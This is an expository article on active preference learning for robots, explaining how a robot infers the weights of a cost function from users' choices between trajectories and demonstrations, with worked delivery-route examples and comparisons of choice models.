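# Active preference learning for robots: inferring a cost function from users' choices between behaviours

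## What a robot has to be told, and three ways to tell it

In active preference learning, a robot learns how its user wants a task done by showing them two or more ways of doing it and asking which they prefer. From a series of these choices, the robot estimates what the user cares about and how much. Researchers have tried the method on delivery robots, robot arms and simulated cars, mostly intending it for users who are not roboticists.

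A robot that already drives well can have several safe routes to its goal and still not know which one people would accept. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, describe an industrial site where transport robots share the floor with pedestrians and human-driven vehicles. Given a map, such a robot can get from the loading dock to the assembly line without hitting anything, usually by many routes. The map does not show that staff keep one aisle for forklifts, or that they would rather not have robots cutting through a busy corner. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, study a similar problem outdoors, where a delivery robot has to trade travel time against terrain. How much grass is acceptable depends on whether the robot has wheels or legs and on how much risk its user will take.

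### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions a robot goes through from the start of a task to its end. Many authors call it a path or a behaviour. A user can watch a trajectory and form an opinion of it.

A feature is a measured property of a trajectory. The thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives average speed and minimum distance to the nearest car as examples from driving. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu use a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, and their features are the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays. They measure each feature at every step and add up the values along the trajectory. Other researchers average the values or give later steps less weight.

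A weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts. Put together, features and weights make a cost function, a formula that scores a trajectory, with lower scores being better:

c(P, w) = w1·f1(P) + w2·f2(P) + … + wd·fd(P)

Here P is a trajectory, f1 to fd are its d features, and w is the list of weights. A planner is a program that searches the trajectories available to the robot and returns the one with the lowest cost for a given w.

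Suppose the delivery robot has three routes, and only two features matter, travel time in seconds and metres driven through an area where people walk. If the weight on time is fixed at 1, the other weight is the number of extra seconds the user would accept to avoid driving one metre through that area.

| Route | Time (s) | Metres among people | Cost at weight 0.5 | Cost at weight 1.5 | Cost at weight 4 |
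|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60 | 20 | 70 | 90 | 140 |
| Edge | 70 | 8 | 74 | 82 | 102 |
| Perimeter | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The planner returns the direct route for a user whose weight is 0.5, the edge route for a weight of 1.5, and the perimeter route for a weight of 4. Wilde and colleagues built their cost function this way, with time as the common unit and a weight for each constraint that the user's traffic rules impose.

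Much of the literature uses a reward function instead, which is a cost function with the sign reversed, so the trajectory with the least cost has the most reward. Wilde, Kulić and Smith use both in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, with a cost for a mobile robot and a reward for a simulated car. Their planner could always find the best path for the mobile robot, but the optimiser for the car sometimes returned a worse one, so they checked its output against a set of stored paths.

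The features are usually given in advance, and the weights are unknown. The working assumption is that the user judges trajectories by a hidden cost function of this form. People need not have such numbers in their heads, as long as they choose roughly as though they did.

### Writing, demonstrating, choosing

A person can write down the weights, or rules that do the same job. Wilde and colleagues report that trained staff design the traffic rules for robots on industrial sites, and they built an interface that lets ordinary users draw one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid on a map. A programmer can also write a reward function and let the robot discover behaviour that scores well on it, as in reinforcement learning. In either case, the person has to say beforehand what they want, in a form the planner can use, and needs some sense of how each rule or number will affect the robot's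 movements. The user in the table would have to come up with "1.5 seconds per metre" unprompted.

A second way is to demonstrate the task, by guiding the arm by hand or driving the robot by remote control. The robot then looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstration, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The user doesn't have to supply numbers but must be skilled enough to demonstrate the task. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) gives throwing a basketball as an example of a task that people find hard to demonstrate to a robot. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of moving an arm with many joints and performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre.

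The user can also compare finished trajectories and choose the better one. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) is meant for an expert who can neither design a reward function nor show the robot what to do, but can tell which of two attempts was better. A choice between two options carries much less information than a demonstration, which is a whole trajectory. The choice carries at most one bit, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out.

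All three methods supply the same missing weights, so a robot can use more than one. Wilde and colleagues let users write rules, then use choices to find out which rules the users would relax. Palan and colleagues (2019) start from demonstrations in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Merker and colleagues also start from demonstrations, and use choices only for features that the demonstrations left unclear. In practice, people often argue more about the order and proportion in which to use the methods than about which one is best.

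### What "active" adds

A robot could learn from choices passively. Somebody would collect comparisons, perhaps between trajectories drawn at random, and the robot would fit weights to whatever answers came in. In active preference learning the robot selects each query itself, in the light of the answers so far. (A query is the set of trajectories, usually two, from which the user picks.)

Suppose the robot offers the direct route and the perimeter route from the table, and the user picks the perimeter. Then 60 + 20w must be at least 90, so the weight w on walking-area metres is at least 1.5. Asking the user to choose between the direct route and the edge route would now waste their time, because anyone with a weight above about 0.83 prefers the edge. Asking about the edge and the perimeter is useful, because their costs are equal at a weight of 2.5 and the answer shows whether the user's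 weight is above or below that. The robot can then stop without finding the exact weight, because every weight still possible leads to the same route.

With one unknown weight, anybody could work out on paper which query to ask. But the mobile robot of Wilde and colleagues has 19 features, and a random query can easily provide almost no information. The reward function a robot learns also depends strongly on the situations and trajectories it met in training, which gave Sadigh and colleagues another reason to let the system choose the queries. In simulated driving, their method converged faster than versions that were not active or did not construct their own queries.

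Merker and colleagues draw a similar contrast for a robot that has noticed a gap in what it was taught about some features. It can passively request more demonstrations from a person who has already struggled to convey those features, or it can generate its own queries about them.

The procedure is a loop of five steps.

1. Propose. The robot generates candidate trajectories and selects a pair. Tung and colleagues sample weights that the robot still considers possible, keep a varied subset, plan the best trajectory for each and then look for the most informative pair among the results. Other systems pick from a stock of trajectories made beforehand.
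2. Show. The user sees both options, often on a screen. Wilde and colleagues drew the two routes on the site map and listed how long each would take and which of the user's own rules it would break.
3. Choose. The user picks one. Two options are usual because comparing many at once is more demanding.
4. Update. If the user picks P over Q, the robot infers that c(P, w) ≤ c(Q, w). Because the cost is a weighted sum, this inequality draws a flat boundary through the space of possible weights, with the user's weights on one side. A robot that trusts the answer completely discards the other side. More often it allows for mistakes by means of a choice model, the assumed probability that a user with given weights picks each option. It then multiplies its previous probability for each set of weights by the probability of the observed answer under those weights, and rescales. The result is its new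 belief.
5. Plan. The planner takes an estimate of the weights, for example the average over the belief, and returns the cheapest trajectory. The robot then asks again or stops.

Sessions are short, and Wilde and colleagues capped theirs at 20 questions. Whenever the same delivery comes up again, their method offers the user's favourite route so far as one of the two options, so the robot can drive an approved route while it is still learning.

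### From handwriting samples to robots

Measuring preference through comparisons began in psychology. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, a theory of how an observer compares specimens, such as handwriting samples or shades of grey, two at a time. In his theory, the observer's reaction to each specimen varies from one occasion to the next, so the same person may judge the same pair differently. With enough judgements, one can still place the specimens on a common scale. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simple formula for the probability that one item beats another. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed an equivalent model for chess tournaments more than twenty years earlier. Bradley's later *Paired Comparisons* lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main areas of application. Merker and colleagues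 build their choice model on Bradley and Terry's formula.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) describes the classic use of paired comparison, which is to rank the items compared, often by giving each a single rating. But a robot has to plan new trajectories, such as the one for tomorrow's delivery, that nobody has compared with anything, and ratings of past routes don't help it do that. Attaching the preference to features of the trajectories avoids this problem, provided the features are the right ones.

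The other precursor is preference elicitation, the part of decision-support research that deals with what to ask a person before recommending something. Akrour and colleagues credit two systems. In the first, from 2008, a user ranked candidate renderings of an image until a good one appeared. The second, from 2010, was an online recommender that offered a small set of options, let the user pick one, and kept a probability distribution over the user's weights.

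Akrour and colleagues brought this to robotics with swarms in mind, because a swarm's desired behaviour belongs to the group and it is unclear what reward any single robot should get. But their experiments were two simulated problems (a car climbing a hill and a model of cancer treatment), and a program stood in for the expert. Two years later, Daniel and colleagues used active queries with a real grasping robot. They asked for numerical ratings because they thought rankings provided too little information, so their method is related to preference learning but not a clear example of it. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues developed the form that much later work follows, with pairs of continuous trajectories, a belief over weights, and queries that the system constructs itself. They tested it in simulated driving and then with real people.

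From 2018 a group around Nils Wilde at the University of Waterloo adapted the method to mobile robots on industrial sites. Sadigh's features describe the robot and its motion, whereas Wilde's come from rules the user has drawn on the map. In *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, Wilde describes how the group first assumed that the user never answers wrongly and later dropped that assumption. The papers from 2026 keep the loop but add to it. Tung and colleagues let the robot imagine altered surroundings in which the differences between two trajectories would be more informative, and Merker and colleagues have the robot tell the user which features to attend to.

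### Where researchers disagree

Wilde and colleagues say the whole method depends on selecting options so that a few queries are enough, and on whether the user can choose between them reliably.

Rules for selecting queries differ mainly in what the robot should try to become certain about. Two common rules, volume removal and information gain, choose queries that reduce uncertainty about the weights. Regret, the rule Wilde's group favours, considers how bad the resulting trajectory could be. Computing time also matters because the user has to wait while the robot chooses each query. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) generates several queries at once for that reason.

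A user's choice may be unreliable because the two routes are so alike that the pick is nearly random, or because the user is reacting to something the robot does not measure.

That second possibility leads to a dispute over the cost function. Engineers normally write the features by hand. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues argue that a poor set of features can produce a model that misses what users want, however well the robot learns the weights. Others object to the weighted sum, which they consider too simple to represent human preferences.

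The last question is whether weights learned in one environment hold in another. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, report that theirs carry over to new environments in grid worlds and on real street maps. Researchers disagree about how to measure this, because weights close to the user's true ones can still produce a route the user dislikes, and weights far from them can produce the right one.

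## The case for inferring a cost function from choices

People who favour learning from choices first argue that the alternatives, such as numerical scores and demonstrations, are hard for users. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) argue that people cannot reliably score what a robot has just done. They add that even experts have trouble operating a robot with more than a few joints, or give demonstrations that fall short of the best behaviour.

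The objection to asking users for numbers covers two requests. A robot could ask for the weights themselves, a request that Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, consider unintuitive. Or it could ask for a score, such as seven out of ten for the trajectory just shown. The user then has to use the same scale for the whole session, so that an early seven still means the same after they have seen much better driving. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, write that ratings put a higher cognitive load on users than comparisons do. Saying that users cannot give numbers is probably too strong, though, since Daniel and colleagues used numerical ratings with a real grasping robot.

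Even perfectly skilled users may demonstrate something other than what they want. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite a driving study suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do in their own demonstrations.

Asking users to choose between two finished trajectories avoids most of these problems. They don't have to operate the robot or keep a rating scale consistent. They also judge the robot's behaviour, which is what they care about. As Wilde and colleagues write in their paper on maximum regret, users have no interest in which weights a planner uses. The method assumes that people can tell which of two trajectories they prefer, and that they answer accordingly most of the time.

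### At most one bit per answer

The drawback is that each answer carries very little information. A bit is the amount of uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. A question with two possible answers can remove at most one bit of uncertainty about the weights, and it removes a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the user never errs. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the limit in *APReL* with a car at an intersection. The user sees the car speed up in one trajectory and slow down in the other, but the user's choice gives the robot at most one bit, however much the two clips show.

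Twenty error-free answers can provide 20 bits, enough in principle to single out one possibility among about a million. But the number of possible weight combinations grows quickly with the number of features. If a robot has 19 features and each weight can only be low, medium or high, there are 3^19 combinations, more than a billion, and picking one out takes about 30 bits. A session of 20 questions can't do that, even with perfect questions and a perfect user. It can still find a good route, since many combinations of weights lead the planner to the same route.

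The information in a choice grows slowly with the number of options shown. A pick among K options carries at most log2 K bits, so four options give at most two bits and eight give at most three, but the user has to watch every option. Per trajectory watched, the maximum is 0.5 bits for a pair, 0.53 for three options, 0.5 for four and 0.38 for eight. A full ranking carries more (up to about 4.6 bits for four trajectories), but it requires more judgements from the user.

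### An error-free user

What a robot can conclude from an answer depends on how it assumes people choose. A small example shows the differences between the usual assumptions. A delivery robot scores its routes by

cost = minutes + w × (tens of metres through a pedestrian area)

so w is the number of extra minutes the user would accept to spare pedestrians ten metres of robot traffic. There are three routes. The robot considers three values of w, all equally likely at the start.

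| Route | Minutes | Metres among pedestrians | Cost at w = 0.5 | Cost at w = 1.5 | Cost at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 14 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 10 |

Route A is best for a user with w = 0.5, route C for w = 1.5 and route B for w = 3. The robot shows A and B, and the user picks B.

The simplest assumption is that users always pick the option with the lower cost. Then B's cost is no higher than A's, which means 9 ≤ 5 + 3w, so w is at least 4/3. This rules out the candidate 0.5, and the other two now have probability 1/2 each.

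With more features the same step works in more dimensions. If the user picks P over Q, the true weights satisfy

w1·[f1(P) − f1(Q)] + … + wd·[fd(P) − fd(Q)] ≤ 0

which is a linear inequality in the weights. Each one draws a flat boundary, so after several answers the surviving weights form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and each further answer can slice a piece off it.

Wilde and colleagues used this model for the transport robot in their user study, and had to set the polyhedron's size before the first question. The weight for a penalty, such as the one for entering an area the user wants robots to avoid, could initially be anywhere between zero and the total time needed to drive every edge of the map. Users draw roads to attract robots, so driving along a road has a negative weight. If that reward exceeded the time spent on the road, the robot could keep lowering its cost by driving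 in circles. To prevent this, they kept the reward for each stretch of road just below the time it takes to drive it.

In the three-route example, the robot begins with log2 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty. The user has a one-in-three chance of picking A, which would leave one candidate, and a two-in-three chance of picking B, which would leave two. On average, the question removes 0.92 bits, less than a full bit because B is twice as likely as A.

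The error-free model cannot recover from a mistaken answer. Suppose the user's weight w is really 0.5 and they tap B by accident. The robot then permanently rules out the true weight. If the user later picks A over C, which requires w to be at most 1, no weight fits both answers.

### A fixed error rate

A weaker assumption is that the user picks the lower-cost option with some fixed probability p, greater than one half, and the other option with probability 1 − p. Setting p to 1 gives the error-free user.

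The robot can no longer discard candidates, so it reweighs them with Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ (probability of this answer if w is true) × (old belief in w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. With p = 0.9, the answer B has probability 0.1 if w is 0.5, and 0.9 if w is 1.5 or 3. Dividing by the total of 1.9 gives beliefs of about 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47. The value 0.5 is now unlikely but not ruled out, and a few answers in its favour would raise its probability again.

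The robot multiplies in one such probability for each answer. This assumes that each answer depends only on the weights and the current question, so the order of the questions doesn't matter and users don't tire or change their minds. Because users can make errors, repeating a question gives the robot more information. With p = 0.9, one answer shifts the odds by a factor of 9, and two matching answers shift them by a factor of 81. Wilde and colleagues allow repeated questions in their work on equivalence regions. They also prove that their procedure eventually reaches the user's best path if the user is right more than half the time on every pair.

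An equivalence region is a set of weights that share the same best path. In the example, route A is best for every w below 1, route C between 1 and 2, and route B above 2. Wilde and colleagues assign a belief to each of these regions, which are finite in number, and ignore differences within them. The answer "B over A" implies that w is above 4/3, a boundary that falls inside route C's region. When a boundary splits a region like this, they give the answer a probability of one half for that region, so it counts neither for nor against it. Starting from equal beliefs in the three regions, with p = 0.9, the answer would change the beliefs to about 0.07 for A's region, 0.33 for C's and 0.60 for B's.

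Wilde and colleagues favour a fixed error rate for a practical reason. Some answers look wrong because the user is thinking of something the robot doesn't measure. For example, a warehouse operator may want different routes on different weekdays, or want robots to keep out of some area for now. Such errors can happen on any pair of behaviours, however far apart their costs are.

Under a fixed error rate, users are as likely to choose wrongly between two near-identical routes as between a good route and a terrible one, which can't be right for ordinary slips of judgement. It is unclear how much harm this does. In the maximum-regret paper, Wilde and colleagues gave the robot a fixed-rate model but simulated a user who erred more often on similar options, and the robot still performed well.

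### Errors that depend on how close the options are

The most common choice model builds that dependence in. If a query contains several options, the probability that a user with weights w picks P is

exp(−β·c(P, w)) / [sum of exp(−β·c(Q, w)) over every option Q in the query]

With two options this reduces to

probability of picking P over Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[c(Q, w) − c(P, w)]))

This is the logistic model, which is Bradley and Terry's formula with each item's strength replaced by the exponential of minus β times its cost. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) call a person who chooses this way "noisily rational" and cite support for the model from psychology and neuroscience. Other researchers dispute how well the model describes people judging robots.

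The parameter β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and as β grows the user's choices approach those of the error-free user. The example measures cost in minutes, so with β = 1 each extra minute of difference in cost multiplies the odds of choosing the better route by e, about 2.7. This user picks the better route 62% of the time when the costs differ by half a minute, 73% at one minute, 88% at two and 99% at five.

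If w is 0.5, B's cost is 2.5 higher than A's, and the user would have given the earlier answer, "B over A", with a probability of only 0.076. If w is 1.5, B's cost is 0.5 lower and the probability is 0.622. If w is 3, B's cost is 5 lower and the probability is 0.993. The three probabilities add up to 1.69, and dividing each by that total gives beliefs of about 0.04, 0.37 and 0.59 in the three values of w.

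| Assumed user | Belief in w = 0.5 | Belief in w = 1.5 | Belief in w = 3 | Mean of w | Best route at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | C |
| Error-free | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.25 | B |
| Fixed rate, p = 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2.16 | B |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 2.34 | B |
| Logistic, β = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.82 | C |

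Under the logistic model with β = 1, the answer supports w = 3 more strongly than w = 1.5, although both are consistent with it. A user with w = 3 would almost certainly have picked B, while a user with w = 1.5 would have found the choice close and might well have chosen differently. Under the fixed-rate model, the answer supports both values equally. If the robot assumes the user is very erratic, with β = 0.1, the answer changes its estimate so little that it keeps driving route C. The same answer can therefore lead to different routes, depending on how reliable the robot assumes the user to be.

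Noise also makes the question less informative. Under the logistic model with β = 1, asking about A and B removes 0.52 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 0.92 for an error-free user.

A close alternative, the probit model, comes from Thurstone's theory of varying reactions. It assumes that the variation follows a bell curve, so the probability of picking P is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of [c(Q, w) − c(P, w)] / (√2·σ), where σ is the size of the variation. A large σ has the same effect as a small β. Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, uses this model in the part that drops the weighted sum.

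### An "About Equal" answer

All of these models force a pick. A user who sees no difference has to guess, and the robot then treats the guess as evidence. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "About Equal", by adapting a model of indifference from management science that dates from 1977. It has a threshold δ, at least zero, for the smallest difference the user can perceive. With β set to 1, the probabilities are

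picks P = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + c(P, w) − c(Q, w)))

picks Q = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + c(Q, w) − c(P, w)))

answers "About Equal" = (exp(2δ) − 1) × (probability of P) × (probability of Q)

The three probabilities add up to one. If δ is zero, the third probability is zero and the model reduces to the ordinary logistic model. The product in the last line is largest when neither option is a clear favourite. At δ = 1, the value Bıyık and colleagues used in their simulations, a user comparing two options of equal cost would answer "About Equal" 46% of the time and pick each option 27% of the time.

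The robot can learn a good deal from an "About Equal" answer. Suppose the user in the example had given that answer about routes A and B. Its probability is 0.15 if w is 0.5, 0.44 if w is 1.5 and under 0.02 if w is 3. The robot's beliefs in these candidates would become about 0.25, 0.72 and 0.03, so it would be fairly sure of the middle one. The two routes have the same cost at w = 4/3, so a user who can't choose between them probably has a weight nearby. Offering the option also makes the other answers stronger evidence. If the user could have said "About Equal" but picked B, the robot's belief in w = 3 would be 0.71, up from 0.59 without the option.

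In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, the extra answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. The simulated users chose by the same formulas the robot used to learn, so the result shows how much the option helps if people behave this way. The researchers left the option out of their tests with human participants. People surely differ in how small a difference they notice, and the researchers describe an extension in which the robot learns δ for each user along with the weights.

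### What choices leave open: scale

Under the error-free model, a user's choices can determine only the ratios between the weights, not their overall size, however many choices the user makes. Bıyık and Sadigh point out that w and any positive multiple of w produce the same preferences. For example, a user who puts 1 on minutes and 1.5 on pedestrian metres makes the same choices as one who puts 10 on minutes and 15 on pedestrian metres.

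This doesn't harm planning, because the planner also returns the same route for both users. But the robot needs a convention to keep the weights from drifting. It can fix one weight, as in the example, where each minute counts as 1. Bıyık and Sadigh instead limit the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) to at most 1.

In the logistic model the size of the weights does matter, because the formula multiplies β by a difference in cost. Doubling every weight doubles every difference and makes the user more decisive, but halving β at the same time cancels the effect. A user with large weights and a low β is therefore indistinguishable from one with small weights and a high β, so researchers have to fix one of the two. The basic formula in *Asking Easy Questions* has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1, so the length of the weight vector determines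 how decisive the user is. A very short vector represents someone who picks almost at random, and limiting the length also limits how decisive the modelled user can be.

If one weight is fixed, as in the three-route example, β has a definite meaning, but it also has a unit. In that example, β = 1 means 1 per minute. If an engineer rewrites the costs in seconds and leaves β at 1, the cost differences of −2.5, 0.5 and 5 become −150, 30 and 300. This change of unit alone makes the robot treat the user as practically infallible.

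In their work on equivalence regions, Wilde and colleagues object that the logistic model makes the user's assumed accuracy depend on how the engineer scaled the features, and on absolute differences where relative ones might matter more. A one-minute difference counts the same between routes of five and six minutes as between routes of 60 and 61. Assuming a fixed error rate avoids both problems. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues rescale the features so that they all vary equally across randomly generated trajectories. This addresses the scaling problem, but a one-minute difference still counts the same on short and long trips.

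### From three candidates to a whole space of weights

The arithmetic is easy with three candidates, but real weights vary continuously, and there are usually several of them. A grid with ten values per weight has 10,000 points for four features and 10^19 for 19, which is far too many to update one by one. Most systems therefore represent the belief by a sample of weights, with more of them where the belief is stronger.

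The usual way to draw the sample is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which takes a random walk through the space of weights.

1. Start at any set of weights.
2. Propose a small random step to a new set.
3. Compute a score for both, the prior belief times the probability of every answer so far, and divide the new score by the old one.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, take the step. If it is less, take the step with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay put.
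5. Record the current position and go back to step 2.

In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to the robot's belief in it. The method needs only the ratio of two scores, so nobody has to compute the total over all possible weights. In the example, a walk at w = 3 would accept a proposed move to 1.5 about 63% of the time and a move to 0.5 about 8% of the time. It would always accept a move from 1.5 to 3.

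Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000 samples with an adaptive version, which adjusts its steps as it goes. To save time, they also replace the logistic formula with a simpler one. It assigns an answer a probability of 1 under weights that agree with it, and under weights that disagree, the value falls exponentially with the difference in cost. In the example, this would give beliefs of 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48, so the robot would not consider w = 3 more likely than w = 1.5, although it did with the logistic formula. The belief is still log-concave, as in the work of Sadigh and colleagues, meaning that its logarithm curves downward everywhere. Such a belief has only one peak, so the random walk can't get stuck on a lower one.

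Finally, the robot needs one set of weights to plan with. Bıyık and Sadigh use the mean of the samples. There is a good argument for this when the cost is a weighted sum, because a trajectory's average cost over all the weights in the belief equals its cost at the average weights. Planning with the mean therefore finds the trajectory with the lowest expected cost. After the answer "B over A", the mean of w is 2.34 under the logistic model with β = 1. Route B then has an expected cost of 9, route C 9.34 and route A about 12, so the robot drives B, although C is only slightly worse.

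The other option is to plan for the most probable weights. Wilde and colleagues do something close to this in their work on equivalence regions, where they return a weight from the region with the highest belief. The two rules can lead to different routes. If the robot's belief were split evenly between w = 0.5 and w = 3, the mean would be 1.75 and the robot would drive route C, which isn't the best route for a user with either weight. But C would cost either user only 1 more than their best route, while B could cost 2.5 more and A could cost 5 more.

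## The case for demonstrations, and for using them before choices

A demonstration can carry more information than a choice, and the difference grows with the length of the demonstration. Suppose a user drives the delivery robot across a site by remote control and can steer in any of four directions at every step. Each step carries up to two bits, so a drive of 20 steps carries up to 40 bits, while 20 choices between pairs carry at most 20. Much of the information in the drive is redundant, because the next few moves are easy to predict once the user has started to go around a busy area, but the upper limit for a demonstration is still much higher than for a choice.

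One demonstration often gives information about several features. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. The robot has to learn three weights, for driving on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal. If the user compares two paths that both reach the goal, one over the rug and one around it, the answer reveals what they think of driving on the rug but nothing about the goal. If the user instead demonstrates the path around the rug, the robot can also infer that reaching the goal is good and that dirtying the rug is bad, because the user could have stopped short of the goal or clipped the edge of the rug but did neither.

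Demonstrations also aren't limited to the behaviours the robot can offer. If every candidate route runs past the loading bay, no answer can reveal that the user would like the robot to follow the outside wall, but a person driving it can take it there. Merker and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with a robot arm carrying a knife past a cat and a stove. Few trajectories in their prepared set stayed clear of both, so the robot had few pairs it could use to ask how to balance the two.

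### Learning from a demonstration

In inverse reinforcement learning, a demonstration is a kind of choice. A user answering a query picks from the two trajectories on the screen, and a user giving a demonstration picks from all the trajectories they could have performed. The usual model is therefore the logistic choice model with a longer sum:

probability of demonstrating P = exp(−β·c(P, w)) / [sum of exp(−β·c(Q, w)) over every trajectory Q the user could have demonstrated]

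As with choices, the model assumes that people are exponentially more likely to demonstrate better trajectories. Jeon and colleagues show that many other signals, such as pushing the arm aside or switching the robot off, fit the same formula once one specifies what the person could have done instead. A robot can therefore combine all these signals into one belief about the cost function. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies this approach to six kinds of feedback.

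Consider the delivery robot with three routes. A is the fastest but runs furthest among pedestrians, B is the slowest and avoids them, and C lies in between. The robot starts with equal belief that w, the weight on driving among pedestrians, is 0.5, 1.5 or 3. The user takes the controls and drives route B. With β = 1, the probability that the user drives B is 0.06 if w is 0.5, 0.31 if w is 1.5 and 0.73 if w is 3. After rescaling, the robot's beliefs are about 0.05, 0.28 and 0.67. When the user only chose B over A, they were 0.04, 0.37 and 0.59. The demonstration is stronger evidence for w = 3 because the user also passed up route C.

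The sum is easy to compute for three routes, but a drive of 20 steps with four directions at each has about a trillion possible trajectories, and an arm that moves continuously has infinitely many. One solution is to estimate the sum from a sample of trajectories. Another is to model the demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) do this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, and point out that nobody can pick a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects what happens next.

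As a shortcut, Bıyık and colleagues leave the sum out of their initial belief, which is then higher for any weights that give the demonstrated trajectories a high reward. This would fail in the three-route example. Route B costs 9 whatever w is, so demonstrating it would teach the robot nothing. Omitting the sum is less of a problem in their experiments, where every weight can be positive or negative and the length of the weight vector is limited.

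### What a demonstration leaves open

Several cost functions can explain the same demonstration. A flawless drive along route C is consistent with every w between 1 and 2. If no weight is fixed in advance, setting all of them to zero explains any demonstration, because every trajectory then costs the same. Demonstrations in varied surroundings narrow the possibilities, but Palan and colleagues point out in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that people find it hard to think up an informative set of surroundings. Building several physical ones may also take too much time or money.

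Users may also lack the skill to give a good demonstration. Remote controls often have fewer degrees of freedom than the robot arm they operate, so the user has to work out how to produce movements the controls don't directly provide. Habits can distort even a well-executed demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues cite research in which people facing risk were consistently too cautious or too bold, depending on what they stood to lose or gain.

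Divided attention is harder to detect. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user who guides an arm carrying a cup of coffee. The user concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the arm passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the user is indifferent to the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

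Their model gives each feature its own rationality coefficient, so that β1 measures how carefully the user attended to the first feature, β2 to the second, and so on:

probability of demonstrating P ∝ exp(−[β1·w1·f1(P) + β2·w2·f2(P) + … + βd·wd·fd(P)])

Each weight appears only in a product with its β. The product for the laptop is zero if the user doesn't care about the laptop (w = 0) or if the user cares but wasn't paying attention (β = 0). More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, because the product stays the same. Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses one β for all features, so it would infer that the laptop doesn't matter.

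### A demonstration first, then questions

Palan and colleagues used both sources, arguing that choices are more accurate than demonstrations but less informative. In their system, DemPref, the user first gives one or more demonstrations, and the robot uses the exponential model to turn them into an initial belief over the weights. The user's choices then update that belief in the usual way. The demonstrations quickly rule out most of the space of weights, which choices alone would do slowly, and the choices then refine the estimate.

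Bıyık and colleagues, who developed the system further, tested the benefit of the initial demonstration in simulations of a car on a highway, a lunar lander and a robot arm reaching for a goal. They measured success by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the weights in the robot's belief and the true weights, which equals 1 when the belief has settled on the true weights. One demonstration followed by 10 questions gave the same alignment as 30 questions alone for the car, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm.

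The researchers found one demonstration reliably useful in all three simulations, but more did not always help. Starting with three demonstrations was better than starting with one for the lander, but for the car this was true only during the first ten questions. For the arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, even for the planning program that stood in for the user, and several poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

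Palan and colleagues also used the demonstration in the queries themselves. In a variant they call iterated correction, each query contains the demonstration and two new trajectories, and the user ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory takes the demonstration's place in the next query, so the user always has at least one reasonable option. This helped most when the first demonstration was bad. In the car simulation, when the first demonstration was the worst of 100, ten queries with the variant did as well as well over 25 queries without it. When it was the best of the 100, ten queries with the variant did as well as about 20 without it.

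### Why in that order

The argument for putting the demonstration first comes from Bıyık and colleagues, who split the total information into two parts:

information from both = information from the demonstration + information the answers add to it

The first part is the same whenever the demonstration comes. The second part depends on the questions, and a robot that has already seen the demonstration can ask about whatever is still unclear. If an error-free user has already driven route A in the three-route example, the robot can infer that w is less than 1 and doesn't need to ask the user to choose between A and B. A robot that starts with questions might well ask that one. Asking for the demonstration first should therefore never be worse, and may be better, if the robot chooses its questions for their expected information.

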